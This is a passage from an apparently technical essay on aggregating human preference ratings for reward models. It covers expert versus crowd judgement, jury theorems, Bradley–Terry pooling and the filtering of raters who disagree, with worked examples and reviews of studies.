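When the models were given only instructions, MFA-trained readers and college-educated readers preferred opposite kinds of text. A majority vote among all the readers would mostly have followed the college-educated group, which was much larger. The MFA-trained readers also agreed much more about quality, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the college-educated readers.

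The experts seem to have reacted to something real in the text. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the first kind of AI excerpts as machine-written, and the higher its score for an excerpt, the less the MFA-trained readers liked it. Clichés and similar features of style accounted for only about 16% of that effect. The college-educated readers did not mark down text that looked machine-written. After the extra training, the detector flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, and the MFA-trained readers came to prefer them too. This suggests they were not just defending human writers, although they had a reason to, since members of their group had written the human excerpts. No reader judged their own work.

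Noticing clichés takes skill, but how much they matter is a question of taste. If a developer wants to know what the public enjoys, the 516 lay readers are better evidence than the 28 experts. But lay readers might come to agree with the experts after reading the same phrases for a whole novel, which would make the experts better judges of what the public will like in the long run. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only short excerpts, so their results can't show whether this would happen.

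In other cases, experts agree mainly because they were trained to. *PO-EMO* (Haider, Eger and colleagues, 2020) asked people which emotions a poem made them feel, with nine options such as sadness, suspense and nostalgia. Its "experts" were three university students of linguistics or literature. At first the students agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers sent them agreement statistics after each batch and had them settle the labels for 48 poems by voting and discussion. Two of the students then continued labelling, with instructions to follow the settled labels when in doubt, and their kappa rose to about 0.70.

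Haider and colleagues also paid crowd raters, who lacked the experts' training and did not see the rest of the poem, to label 59 four-line stanzas. Ten people rated each stanza, and the emotions they chose most often became the crowd's label. The kappa between the crowd's and experts' labels was 0.24. Agreement grew as the researchers pooled more crowd raters. For sadness, it rose from 0.47 with four raters to 0.65 with ten.

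The agreement figures of 0.24 and 0.70 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show an advantage for the experts. The 0.70 is the agreement between two trained people on single lines, while the 0.24 is between a trained pair and an untrained crowd on whole stanzas. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that they encouraged the students to consider how the others would answer. That makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't make anyone a better judge of what a poem makes a reader feel, and each crowd rater was already the best authority on their own feelings. The average kappa between two groups of five crowd raters was up to 0.32, which is similar to the students' agreement before most of their training.

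Expert and non-expert ratings sometimes hardly differ. Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions*, ranked Swedish phrases by how hard they are for learners to understand, using judgements from 27 people who had learned Swedish as a second language and 23 professionals who taught, assessed or researched it. Participants saw four phrases at a time and picked the easiest and the hardest. The researchers used these choices to rank 60 phrases in each of three categories. The learners' rankings correlated with those of the main group of professionals at 0.92 to 0.95. Their correlations with the rankings of three professionals with special knowledge of European language levels were somewhat lower, at 0.81 to 0.93.

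Most of the learners had no professional training, but they all knew from experience what makes Swedish hard. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether an explanation would confuse a beginner might do better to ask beginners than to hire professors.

### Errors that someone can check

The objection about taste is much weaker when a response contains a mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted mistakes, so they knew which answers were wrong. They chose 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not fit.

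Some of the major errors were absurd, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The crowd was 377 US raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, all with strong records on earlier tasks. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting an answer. The "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country.

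Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every version starts at 1000, and a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated version should win about ten times as often as it loses.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
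| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts did the reverse. The crowd's ratings imply that a long correct answer would beat a long one with major errors 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings.

To check whether the crowd's choices reflected a legitimate taste for detail, Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Among short answers, the crowd gave those with major errors an accuracy rating of 955 and the correct ones 963, nearly a tie. The experts were much better at separating accurate from inaccurate answers, though they too missed errors. Taste does not easily explain this difference, because the question was about accuracy and the researchers knew which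 answers contained errors.

It doesn't show that the experts had more relevant knowledge, however, because a rater could doubt Floga without a master's degree. More likely, the experts read more carefully or checked more, and a developer might get some of the same benefit from better pay or stricter attention checks. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise. And they rated answers with a single minor error, such as an invented name, only 25 points below fully correct ones. Raters would have to look up the name to catch that error, and education alone doesn't make people do so.

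Translation gives a better test of professional skill, because a rater can compare a translation with the original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues studied texts from a 2020 machine translation competition. They took ten translations of each test set. People had written two of the Chinese-to-English translations and three of the English-to-German ones. Crowd raters and professional translators scored the same sentences on the same scale from 0 to 6, and both could see the surrounding text. One crowd rater and three professionals, from a group of six, scored each sentence.

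For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, with average scores of 4.34 and 4.29, against 4.03 for the best machine translation. The crowd's top choice, at 5.11, was a machine translation that the professionals had ranked seventh. The crowd ranked the human translations second and seventh, at 5.09 and 5.03. Its scores for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so their exact order means little. More importantly, the crowd mostly missed the difference that the professionals saw between human and machine translations. Each average covered 2,000 sentences, so random errors should largely have cancelled out, and more ratings from the same kind of crowd would probably not have helped much.

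The crowd also undervalued less literal work. Linguists produced one of the English-to-German translations by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could. The professionals scored it 4.32, well above the best machine translation at 3.95. The crowd ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd raters favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the original.

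Professionals might also prefer free translation, so their scores alone don't prove they were right. But Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of six professionals mark every error they found, up to five per sentence, and record its type and severity. A major error usually took off 5 points and a minor one 1 point. The human translations again came first in both languages. For English to German, the machine translations lost more than four times as many points to mistranslations as the human ones did. A bilingual reader can check a marked mistranslation, so this is stronger evidence of skill than a preference. It isn't completely independent, though, because the people who marked the errors were in the same profession as those who gave the scores.

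Other translation studies had similar results. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes work by Castilho and colleagues covering 11 languages. For every language pair, crowd raters scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little when they had the chance. The crowd raters may have missed subtle differences in quality. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, that machines had matched human translators from Chinese to English. According to Freitag and colleagues, this and related work showed that professionals could tell human and machine translations apart where crowd workers could not.

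However, credentials alone were not enough. The competition's own raters for English to German were researchers and translators, yet their ranking matched the error counts poorly. The freely paraphrased human translation came last of the ten on the competition's main score. This may be partly because the raters scored different documents for different systems, with fewer than one usable rating per sentence on average. Even the two groups of professionals whom Freitag and colleagues hired agreed much better about whole systems than about single sentences, where the correlation was only about 0.5. This resembles Jha's finding that rankings can be stable while individual labels are not. A developer who trains a reward model on one expert's label per pair would be relying on these less stable individual judgements.

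### When a crowd matches the experts

Pooling ratings can make up for a lack of individual skill on some tasks. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2023) asked raters whether six-second ultrasound clips showed no B-lines, separate B-lines or merged ones. B-lines are bright streaks that are a sign of congestion in the lungs. The correct answer was the majority vote of six experts: four emergency doctors with specialist ultrasound training, a radiologist and a certified ultrasound technician.

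The crowd used a phone app on which people compete to label medical images for cash prizes. The app showed them the current label after each answer so they could learn, and it counted only the opinions of users who had recently been accurate. Of the 426 people who took part, 114 contributed to the final labels. On the 198 test clips, the crowd's label matched the experts' majority 87.9% of the time, compared with an average of 85.0% for individual experts. That comparison favours the experts, because each had helped to decide the majority. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the other five, the average fell to 80.8%, while the crowd scored 87.4%.

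When the researchers drew smaller samples of the opinions that had passed the accuracy filter, about seven per clip were enough to come close to the crowd's full accuracy. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) similarly found in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* that labels improved and then stabilised as they added crowd raters, on tasks that ranged from medical sentences to sound clips.

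These results are encouraging for anyone who can't afford many experts, but the ultrasound crowd was far from a random sample of the public. Of the users whose opinions counted, 53% reported some medical experience. Users had learned the task from expert labels, which were also used to identify the best of them. The study compared a crowd of seven or more with one expert at a time, and individual users reached only about 80% accuracy after training. Several of the study's authors work for the company behind the app or own shares in it.

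The crowd did worst on the clips where skill seemed to matter most. The correct answer for 70% of the test clips was "no B-lines", and the crowd got 99.3% of these right, compared with 91.5% for the average expert. On clips with separate B-lines, which are harder to spot, the crowd got only 50% right and the average expert 63.9%. There were few such clips, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Still, Duggan and colleagues concede that the crowd may be worse at spotting subtle signs and that their mix of clips could have hidden this.

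The experts agreed unanimously on only 52.5% of the test clips, and no later scan or diagnosis showed who was right about the rest. If one doctor correctly saw a faint B-line that the other five missed, that doctor's answer would count as wrong, and a crowd that also missed the line would get credit for matching the experts.

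## What averaging and majority voting do to skilled judgement

Pooling opinions worked well on most of the ultrasound clips but less well on those with faint signs. A voting theorem explains why pooling can help on one kind of item and hurt on another.

### When a majority is better than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem in 1785. It applies when an odd number of people choose by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, so that knowing whether one is right gives no clue about the others. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

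For five voters, that probability is:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover the cases in which exactly three, four or five voters are right. There are ten ways to choose the three who are right, and five ways to choose the four. If p is 0.6, the total is 0.68, so the majority of five mediocre voters is right more often than any one of them alone. If p is 0.4, the terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.32.

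| Each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | 85% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

Hiring more raters to settle a doubtful label makes the label less likely to be correct if each rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

Raters who are right only 40% of the time do worse than a coin toss, so something must be drawing them towards the wrong answer, such as length or a confident tone. Wu and Aji's study of planted errors gives a realistic case. The crowd's Elo ratings imply that a short correct answer would beat a long one with major errors only about 42% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

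These temptations also break the second condition. Raters who never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts, methods and surroundings, such as a noisy or overheated room. Raters of a preference pair read the same two responses under the same instructions, and often have similar gaps in their knowledge. If one of them believes a false claim about cold remedies, the others are more likely to believe it too.

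One way to restore independence is to hold the shared influences fixed. Among pairs that are all misleading in the same way, one rater's mistake may not help predict the next rater's. But the theorem also requires raters to be right more than half the time on those misleading pairs, and they probably aren't. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which witnesses seem honest but are lying, so most jurors would get the verdict wrong. It describes this as a basic tension in the theorem, because holding more shared circumstances fixed makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters do better than chance in every set of circumstances.

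### One expert and four crowd raters

A hypothetical panel shows how much skilled judgement aggregation can lose. One expert and four crowd raters judge preference pairs that each have a right answer. Of these pairs, 80% are plain and 20% are subtle, with an error that is easy to miss. Within each type, the raters make mistakes independently.

| | Plain pairs | Subtle pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
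| Expert is right | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Each crowd rater is right | 85% | 35% | 75% |
| Majority of the five is right | 98.3% | 40.6% | 86.8% |

The majority is right when the expert and at least two crowd raters are right, or when the expert is wrong but at least three crowd raters are right. On a subtle pair, at least two of the four crowd raters are right 43.7% of the time and at least three are right 12.6% of the time. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.90 × 0.437 + 0.10 × 0.126 = 0.406. On a plain pair, the probability is 0.95 × 0.988 + 0.05 × 0.890 = 0.983. Weighting the two types by how common they are gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.983 + 0.2 × 0.406 = 0.868.

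The developer pays for five ratings per pair and gets worse labels than the expert would have given alone. In 1,000 pairs, the crowd raters correct the expert's mistakes about 38 times and outvote the expert's correct judgement about 110 times. Those 110 are cases of skilled dissent, and 101 of them involve subtle pairs.

The developer might test the raters and still miss the problem. On a random sample of pairs, each crowd rater would be right 75% of the time, well above one half. If their mistakes were independent across all pairs, the majority would be right 93.7% of the time, almost as often as the expert. The real figure is about seven percentage points lower because the crowd raters make their mistakes on the same pairs.

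More crowd raters make the labels worse still:

| Panel | Right on plain pairs | Right on subtle pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Expert and 2 crowd raters | 96.5% | 53.2% | 87.8% |
| Expert and 4 crowd raters | 98.3% | 40.6% | 86.8% |
| Expert and 8 crowd raters | 99.6% | 27.5% | 85.2% |
| Expert and 24 crowd raters | 100.0% | 8.9% | 81.8% |

As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 80%, because it gets every plain pair right and every subtle pair wrong. The panel would also seem increasingly reliable, since a second panel of the same size would nearly always produce the same labels.

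Majority voting is still a sensible rule for a developer who can't tell which of the five is the expert. Following one of them at random would give the right answer only 78.8% of the time. A majority vote of five crowd raters would be right 82.6% of the time, compared with 75% for each rater alone. Replacing one of those five with an expert would add only about four percentage points, although the expert alone would be right 94% of the time.

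The result also depends on how many pairs are subtle. If fewer than about 6% of pairs were subtle, the majority would be more accurate overall than the expert, because it would gain more on plain pairs than it lost on subtle ones. A developer who compares the two on mostly plain pairs could therefore conclude that experts are unnecessary. The ultrasound comparison may have had this problem, since most of its test clips had no B-lines.

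These accuracy figures are invented, but the pattern behind them is plausible. Liu and colleagues note that the same rater may be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. Assuming that raters err independently within each type probably overstates the crowd's accuracy. In the extreme case where the four crowd raters always gave the same answer, they would outvote the expert on every disagreement, and the panel would be right only 75% of the time.

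The developer can improve the panel by making the crowd better at subtle pairs. If training or a checklist raised each crowd rater's accuracy on those pairs from 35% to 60%, the majority would be right 94.4% of the time overall, slightly more often than the expert. The developer could also give the expert's vote more weight, for example based on the expert's log-odds of being right, but would first have to identify the expert.

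### What averaging does differently

When raters give scores, a developer can average them instead of counting votes. Averaging is good at reducing momentary error. If each rater's score is typically off by 1.5 points for independent reasons, the average of n scores is typically off by 1.5/√n, which is 0.67 points with five raters and 0.30 with 25. Averaging doesn't reduce a mistake that all the raters share, however many raters there are.

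The pharmacist gave an answer 2 out of 7 because of a dangerous dose. If four other raters gave it a 5, the average is 4.4. If 24 others did, the average is 4.88, and the pharmacist's rating barely lowers it. Each rater moves the average by the difference between their rating and the others' average, divided by the total number of raters, so knowledge that only one person has counts for less as the panel grows.

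Unlike majority voting, averaging takes into account how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose five people rate two responses on NVIDIA's scale from −3 to +3, where negative ratings favour Response 1. An expert gives −3 because Response 2 is dangerous, and four crowd raters give +1, +1, +1 and −1. Response 2 wins the vote by three to two, but the average is −0.2, slightly in favour of Response 1. The strength of the expert's objection changes the result, but a rater who gave −3 because Response 2 had a bulleted list would have the same influence.

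### The same loss in a pooled reward model

A developer can avoid both voting and averaging by training the reward model on every individual rating. This keeps all the skilled raters' choices in the training data, but they may still not affect which response the model scores higher.

Suppose skilled raters supply 10% of the ratings on a pair and prefer Response A 95% of the time, because Response B contains an error. The other raters prefer A only 40% of the time. The pooled rate is:

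0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.455

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting value for A's score minus B's is ln(0.455/0.545), or about −0.18, so B gets the higher reward. The skilled ratings alone would have put A ahead by 2.94. Including them with the other ratings narrows B's lead from 0.41 to 0.18, but later training will still push the language model towards B.

Collecting more ratings from the same mixture of people doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of −0.18 more precise. For A to win, skilled raters would have to supply more than about 18% of the ratings, or the others would have to get better at spotting the error. The example considers only this pair, but a real reward model also learns from similar pairs, so it might learn the skilled raters' judgement from pairs where more people noticed the error. Or it might learn the crowd's mistake and apply it to new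 responses.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooling does when there are more than two responses to rank. They call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes the rater's identity, and so also what the rater knows. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, a term borrowed from voting that here means a response's average chance of winning a comparison with the other responses.

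When training has found the best-fitting scores, the average win rate that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for each response equals its average observed win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as the observed averages. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists, but this doesn't change the order.

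This ranking can override even a skilled majority. Suppose three skilled raters and two crowd raters compare three responses. A is correct but blunt, B is polished but contains an error, and C is vague. The skilled raters all rank them A, B, C, while both crowd raters rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
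| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these results puts B about 0.31 above A, and C about 1.24 below A. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. The highest-rewarded response can therefore depend on which other responses are included in the comparison.

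The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three skilled raters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Most raters don't know enough about the training process to try this, but a group with a stake in the result might.

### Strong reasons and weak preferences

A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The developer trains on the users' preferences, so the chatbot mentions the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for the majority, but some poorer students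 no longer learn how they could afford to study.

If, for example, 20% of users gain 10 points from the information and 80% lose 1 point, the average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But only 20% of the comparisons favour including the information, so the reward model gives the response that includes it a lower score. Like the low-income students, the pharmacist has a strong reason for preferring one response, while many others mildly prefer the other.

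Each rater contributes a response's percentile in their own ranking, not the strength of their preference. A pharmacist who thinks an answer could kill someone can only rank it last, and another rater can do the same to an answer that is merely dull. This gives a small group with extreme views less power than it would have if the developer averaged the strength of everyone's preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such a group could be dangerous. But it is a disadvantage when a skilled rater dissents, because their reason may be strong and correct.

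Pooling is harmless when hidden influences add the same kind of random noise to every response, independently for each one, because the reward model then ranks responses by their average value to the raters. Momentary errors may roughly meet this condition, but differences in knowledge don't, because a pharmacist disagrees with other raters mainly on responses that contain a pharmacological mistake.

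A better method of fitting the data can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The developer needs some other information, such as who made each judgement or how strongly the rater felt.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data, where the reward model's scores followed the Borda count closely and differed from the average values. They then used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, and tested the models on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

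| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful response on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response almost seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The raters in this experiment differed in their instructions rather than their skill, so the result is only indirect evidence about experts. It does show that a reward model can apply the relevant judgements unreliably even when they make up half of its training data.

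### How many raters each item needs

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between rating many items a few times each and rating a few items many times. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines this choice for tests that compare two AI models. The research was done at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, and the final version appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

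The study simulated ratings with a program fitted to five sets of labels from real datasets. For each item, the program draws a spread of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", and then draws K human ratings from it. Model A gives K answers drawn from the same spread, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's answers come from a version mixed with random noise, so B is worse by design. The study varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and K from 1 to 500 to find the smallest total that could reliably show that A was better.

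They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from the human distribution. The table gives the results when the noise made up 30% of Model B's mixture.

| What people rated | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: best K |
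|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, with raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job changes mentioned in tweets | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five cases. The exception had twelve possible labels, and the most common label on a typical item received only about 27% of the ratings, so identifying it probably took many ratings. For total variation, the best number of ratings per item was at least 40 in all five cases.

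The difference arises because an extra rating affects a majority label only if it changes which answer is in front. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic:

| Ratings of the comment | Chance that the majority says "toxic" | Typical error in the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 46 points |
| 5 | 84% | 20 points |
| 25 | 98% | 9 points |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 5 points |

Going from 25 ratings per comment to 100 barely changes the label but halves the error in the estimated share of people who find the comment toxic. If the developer only wants labels, the 75 extra ratings would be more useful on other comments. With a single rating, the estimated share is always 0% or 100%, so the developer can't distinguish a comment that 70% of people find toxic from one that 95% do.

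Pandita and colleagues add a reason specific to comparing models. As K grows, the noise in Model B's answers also averages out, so its most common answer matches the most common human answer more often and its accuracy gets closer to Model A's. The same budget also covers fewer items. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item, but only 56% with 25. A still scored better on total variation 77% of the time with 25 ratings per item, and 87% with 250.

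*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a post for a general audience by two of the paper's researchers, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary. That advice applies to measuring the spread of opinion, not to majority labels, for which the paper mostly favours one or two raters per item. An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), similarly found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

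The exact numbers for total variation deserve some caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings, at 120 per item, covers only about eight comments, and a budget of 250, at 240 per item, covers one tweet. Few developers would trust a test that small, because the items might not represent what users ask. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the lowest p-values, the best K for total variation was between 1 and 8. They also didn't have the budget to check the simulations by collecting new ratings.

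The program also treats every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater's consistency across the many items they judge. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

Both studies are about evaluating finished models rather than training reward models, and neither measures whether the human majority is right. The simulations define the most common human answer as correct. Adding more raters of the same kind would only reproduce the crowd's errors more reliably, as happened on the subtle pairs in the five-rater panel.

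The spread of ratings can still help a developer find the subtle pairs. If a large panel had the same mix of one expert to four crowd raters, about 87% would choose the correct response on a plain pair, but only about 46% on a subtle one. A majority label doesn't show this difference, but a developer who kept the full spread could send the evenly split pairs to an expert. Recognising those pairs would require enough ratings for each one. With five ratings, the estimated share for a subtle pair would typically be off by about 22 points, so many subtle pairs would look plain.

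## Removing raters and ratings that disagree with the rest

Many developers try to remove carelessness and mistakes by discarding some judgements before they combine the rest. They can use four filters, each of which compares a judgement with something different.

| Filter | What the developer compares | What the developer removes |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by staff | A candidate's judgements with those of the developer's own staff | The candidate |
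| Dropping raters who disagree | A rater's judgements with other raters' judgements, over many items | Everything the rater contributed |
| Dropping outlying ratings | One rating with the other ratings of the same item | That rating |
| Dropping inconsistent raters | A rater's judgements with the same rater's other judgements | Everything the rater contributed |

Only the check for inconsistency ignores what other people think, so any of the other three can mistake skilled dissent for error.

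### Agreement with the developer's staff

In 2022, OpenAI chose its main group of InstructGPT contractors partly by how often their judgements matched those of its own researchers. Anthropic did not screen raters by agreement for the helpfulness and harmlessness data it published that year. Both companies may have changed their methods since.

Coyne regards testing raters against the developer's own labels as a clear sign of the extension model, in which raters apply the developer's judgement to new cases. Screening raters this way makes sense for that purpose. If raters are supposed to know things the developer doesn't, it makes sense only when the developer's staff have the right answers to the test questions.

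Of the three hypothetical raters who each judged 100 pairs, Ana scores 100 on the screen and Ben and Carla score 80 each if the staff make the same 20 mistakes as the majority. If the staff know the correct responses, Ben scores 100, Ana 80 and Carla 60. The screen can therefore reject the best rater or identify him, depending on who wrote the answer key. A developer without the relevant knowledge could ask an outside specialist to confirm the answers first.

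OpenAI's screening test doesn't seem to have increased agreement among its raters, since contractors hired without the test agreed with one another slightly more often than those who had passed it.

### Raters who often disagree with others

The best case for dropping raters who often disagree comes from *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019). It proposes finding the most accurate people in a group, without knowing the right answers, by choosing those whose decisions are most similar to everyone else's.

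When there are two possible answers, two people agree if both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q, and their mistakes are independent, then:

P(they agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the second person is right 75% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 70% of items, and someone who is right 70% of the time will agree on 60%. In general, the gap in agreement is the gap in accuracy multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the second person's accuracy. So the more accurate person agrees more often if the second person is usually right, equally often if the second person is only guessing (q = 0.5), and less often if the second person is usually wrong. A more accurate person also has higher average agreement with a whole group, provided the others are right more than half the time on average.

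Kurvers and colleagues tested this on four datasets with known answers. For the medical images, the answers came from later diagnoses or tissue samples.

| Task | Raters | Items | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma in images of skin lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasts of political and economic events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
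| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

These strong correlations were useful for prediction. People chosen for their agreement on one set of items were also more accurate than average on other items, and 20 to 30 decisions were usually enough to choose them. Accurate people tended to be more alike in their decisions than inaccurate people, who made many different errors.

However, the method works only if people are right more than half the time on average. Simulations with correlated decisions mostly gave the same result, so people can share some mistakes, but the method can fail if the correlations differ systematically between groups of people or kinds of item. Agreement with others was not associated with accuracy on "wicked" items, which the majority got wrong, so Kurvers and colleagues concede that their method doesn't find the people who can solve these items.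 Everyone in the two medical datasets was a specialist, so those results can't show what would happen to one expert among lay raters.

### The expert on the panel

The hypothetical panel of one expert and four crowd raters breaks the condition about correlations, because its crowd raters are mostly right on plain pairs and mostly wrong on subtle ones. These are the rates at which its members agree:

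| | Plain pairs | Subtle pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and a crowd rater agree | 81.5% | 38.0% | 72.8% |
| Two crowd raters agree | 74.5% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

On subtle pairs, for example, the expert and a crowd rater agree 38.0% of the time, because they are both right with probability 0.90 × 0.35 and both wrong with probability 0.10 × 0.65.

A developer who drops the rater with the lowest overall agreement would keep the expert, but by a margin of only 2.3 points. If everyone's mistakes were independent across all pairs, the formula above would give agreement rates of 72.0% for the expert and 62.5% for the crowd raters, based on their overall accuracies of 94% and 75%. That gap would be 9.5 points. The actual gap is smaller because the crowd raters tend to be wrong about the same pairs, so they agree with one another more often than their accuracy would suggest.

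Such a small gap is easy to miss. The expert's average agreement with the other four raters is 72.8%, while a crowd rater's is 71.1%, which is raised by their agreement with the expert. If the developer measured agreement on 100 pairs, the expert would have a lower average than any given crowd rater roughly a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time on 1,000 pairs.

With more subtle pairs, the filter turns against the expert:

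| Share of pairs that are subtle | Expert is right | Each crowd rater is right | Expert and a crowd rater agree | Two crowd raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 85% | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 94% | 75% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 93% | 65% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| 60% | 92% | 55% | 55.4% | 62.5% |

The expert's agreement rate falls below the crowd raters' once about 30% of pairs are subtle. At 40%, the filter would drop the expert, who is right 93% of the time but has the lowest agreement. A developer might still think the panel suitable for the method, because each crowd rater is right well over half the time. If the crowd raters also shared mistakes within each type of pair, the expert's rate would fall below theirs at a smaller share of subtle pairs. If all four crowd raters always gave the same answer, the expert would have the lowest agreement whatever the share of subtle pairs.

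Developers are most likely to hire experts for difficult prompts, so they should be most careful there about removing raters who disagree with the rest. They could reduce the risk of removing experts by measuring agreement only on pairs where one response is clearly better, if they can identify those pairs. Careless raters would still have low agreement on them, and experts would score well.

### Single ratings that stand apart

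Even when an expert stays on the panel, the rule NVIDIA used for its 2025 dataset can remove the expert's individual ratings, because it keeps only the three closest ratings of each pair. NVIDIA's researchers had already used this rule for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where they describe it as following the practice of the original HelpSteer2 dataset. They also dropped about 10% of the pairs because even the three closest ratings were too far apart.

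The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa after each step. It was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after they removed outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to 0. They conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. This is true, but higher agreement produced this way is little evidence of accuracy. If five raters each toss a coin to choose A or B, at least three will always match, so keeping only the three closest choices would produce perfect agreement from random ratings.

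The filter can also undo the advantage that averaging has over voting. In the earlier example, an expert's −3 against a dangerous response outweighed crowd ratings of +1, +1, +1 and −1, so the average slightly favoured the safe response. The expert's rating is the easiest to remove because it is the strongest. The filter keeps the three closest ratings, which are all +1, so the dangerous response wins.

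A milder filter would remove a rating only if the other four raters all disagreed with it. In 1,000 pairs judged by the hypothetical panel, it would remove about 362 ratings:

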